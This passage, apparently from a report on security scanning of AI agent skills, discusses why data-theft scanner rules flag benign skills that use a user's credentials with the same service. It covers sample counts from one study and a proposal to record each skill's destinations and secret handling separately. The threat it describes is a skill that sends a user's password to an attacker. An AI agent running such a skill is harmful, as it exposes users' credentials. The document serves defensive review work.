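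*Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), written by the publishers of a library of skills for researchers, describes how this affects honest publishers. Scanner rules for data theft repeatedly flagged skills that read the user's key for a service and then contacted that same service. The publishers call these flags systematic false alarms. They have an interest in saying so, but they also report that a similar rule found a real problem, which they fixed.

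Pandey and colleagues' figures suggest that many benign skills have both access to credentials and a way to send data out. In their sample, 397 skills had both, but only 338 skills overall had a threat verdict of any kind. At least 59 of the 397 were therefore benign by the study's own standard, and the true number is probably much higher.

As with the 157 skills, the key's destination matters. BIV does not record where data goes, so its rule can give the same label to a calendar skill that logs in to the user's calendar and to one that sends the password to a thief. Recording the destination would help, but an investigator would still need to find out who controls an unfamiliar address.

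Other evidence from outside the skill, such as the surrounding project that Holzbauer and colleagues checked, can help in the same way. A publisher's history and response to questions are also partly independent of the code.

Koc and colleagues suggest that people review the cases where scanners disagree, and record a skill's declared purpose, behaviour, access, data destinations and handling of secrets as separate entries. A registry could then derive its verdict from those entries. If a publisher showed that an unfamiliar address belonged to the service named in the skill's description, the reviewer could correct the data destinations entry without changing the access entry.
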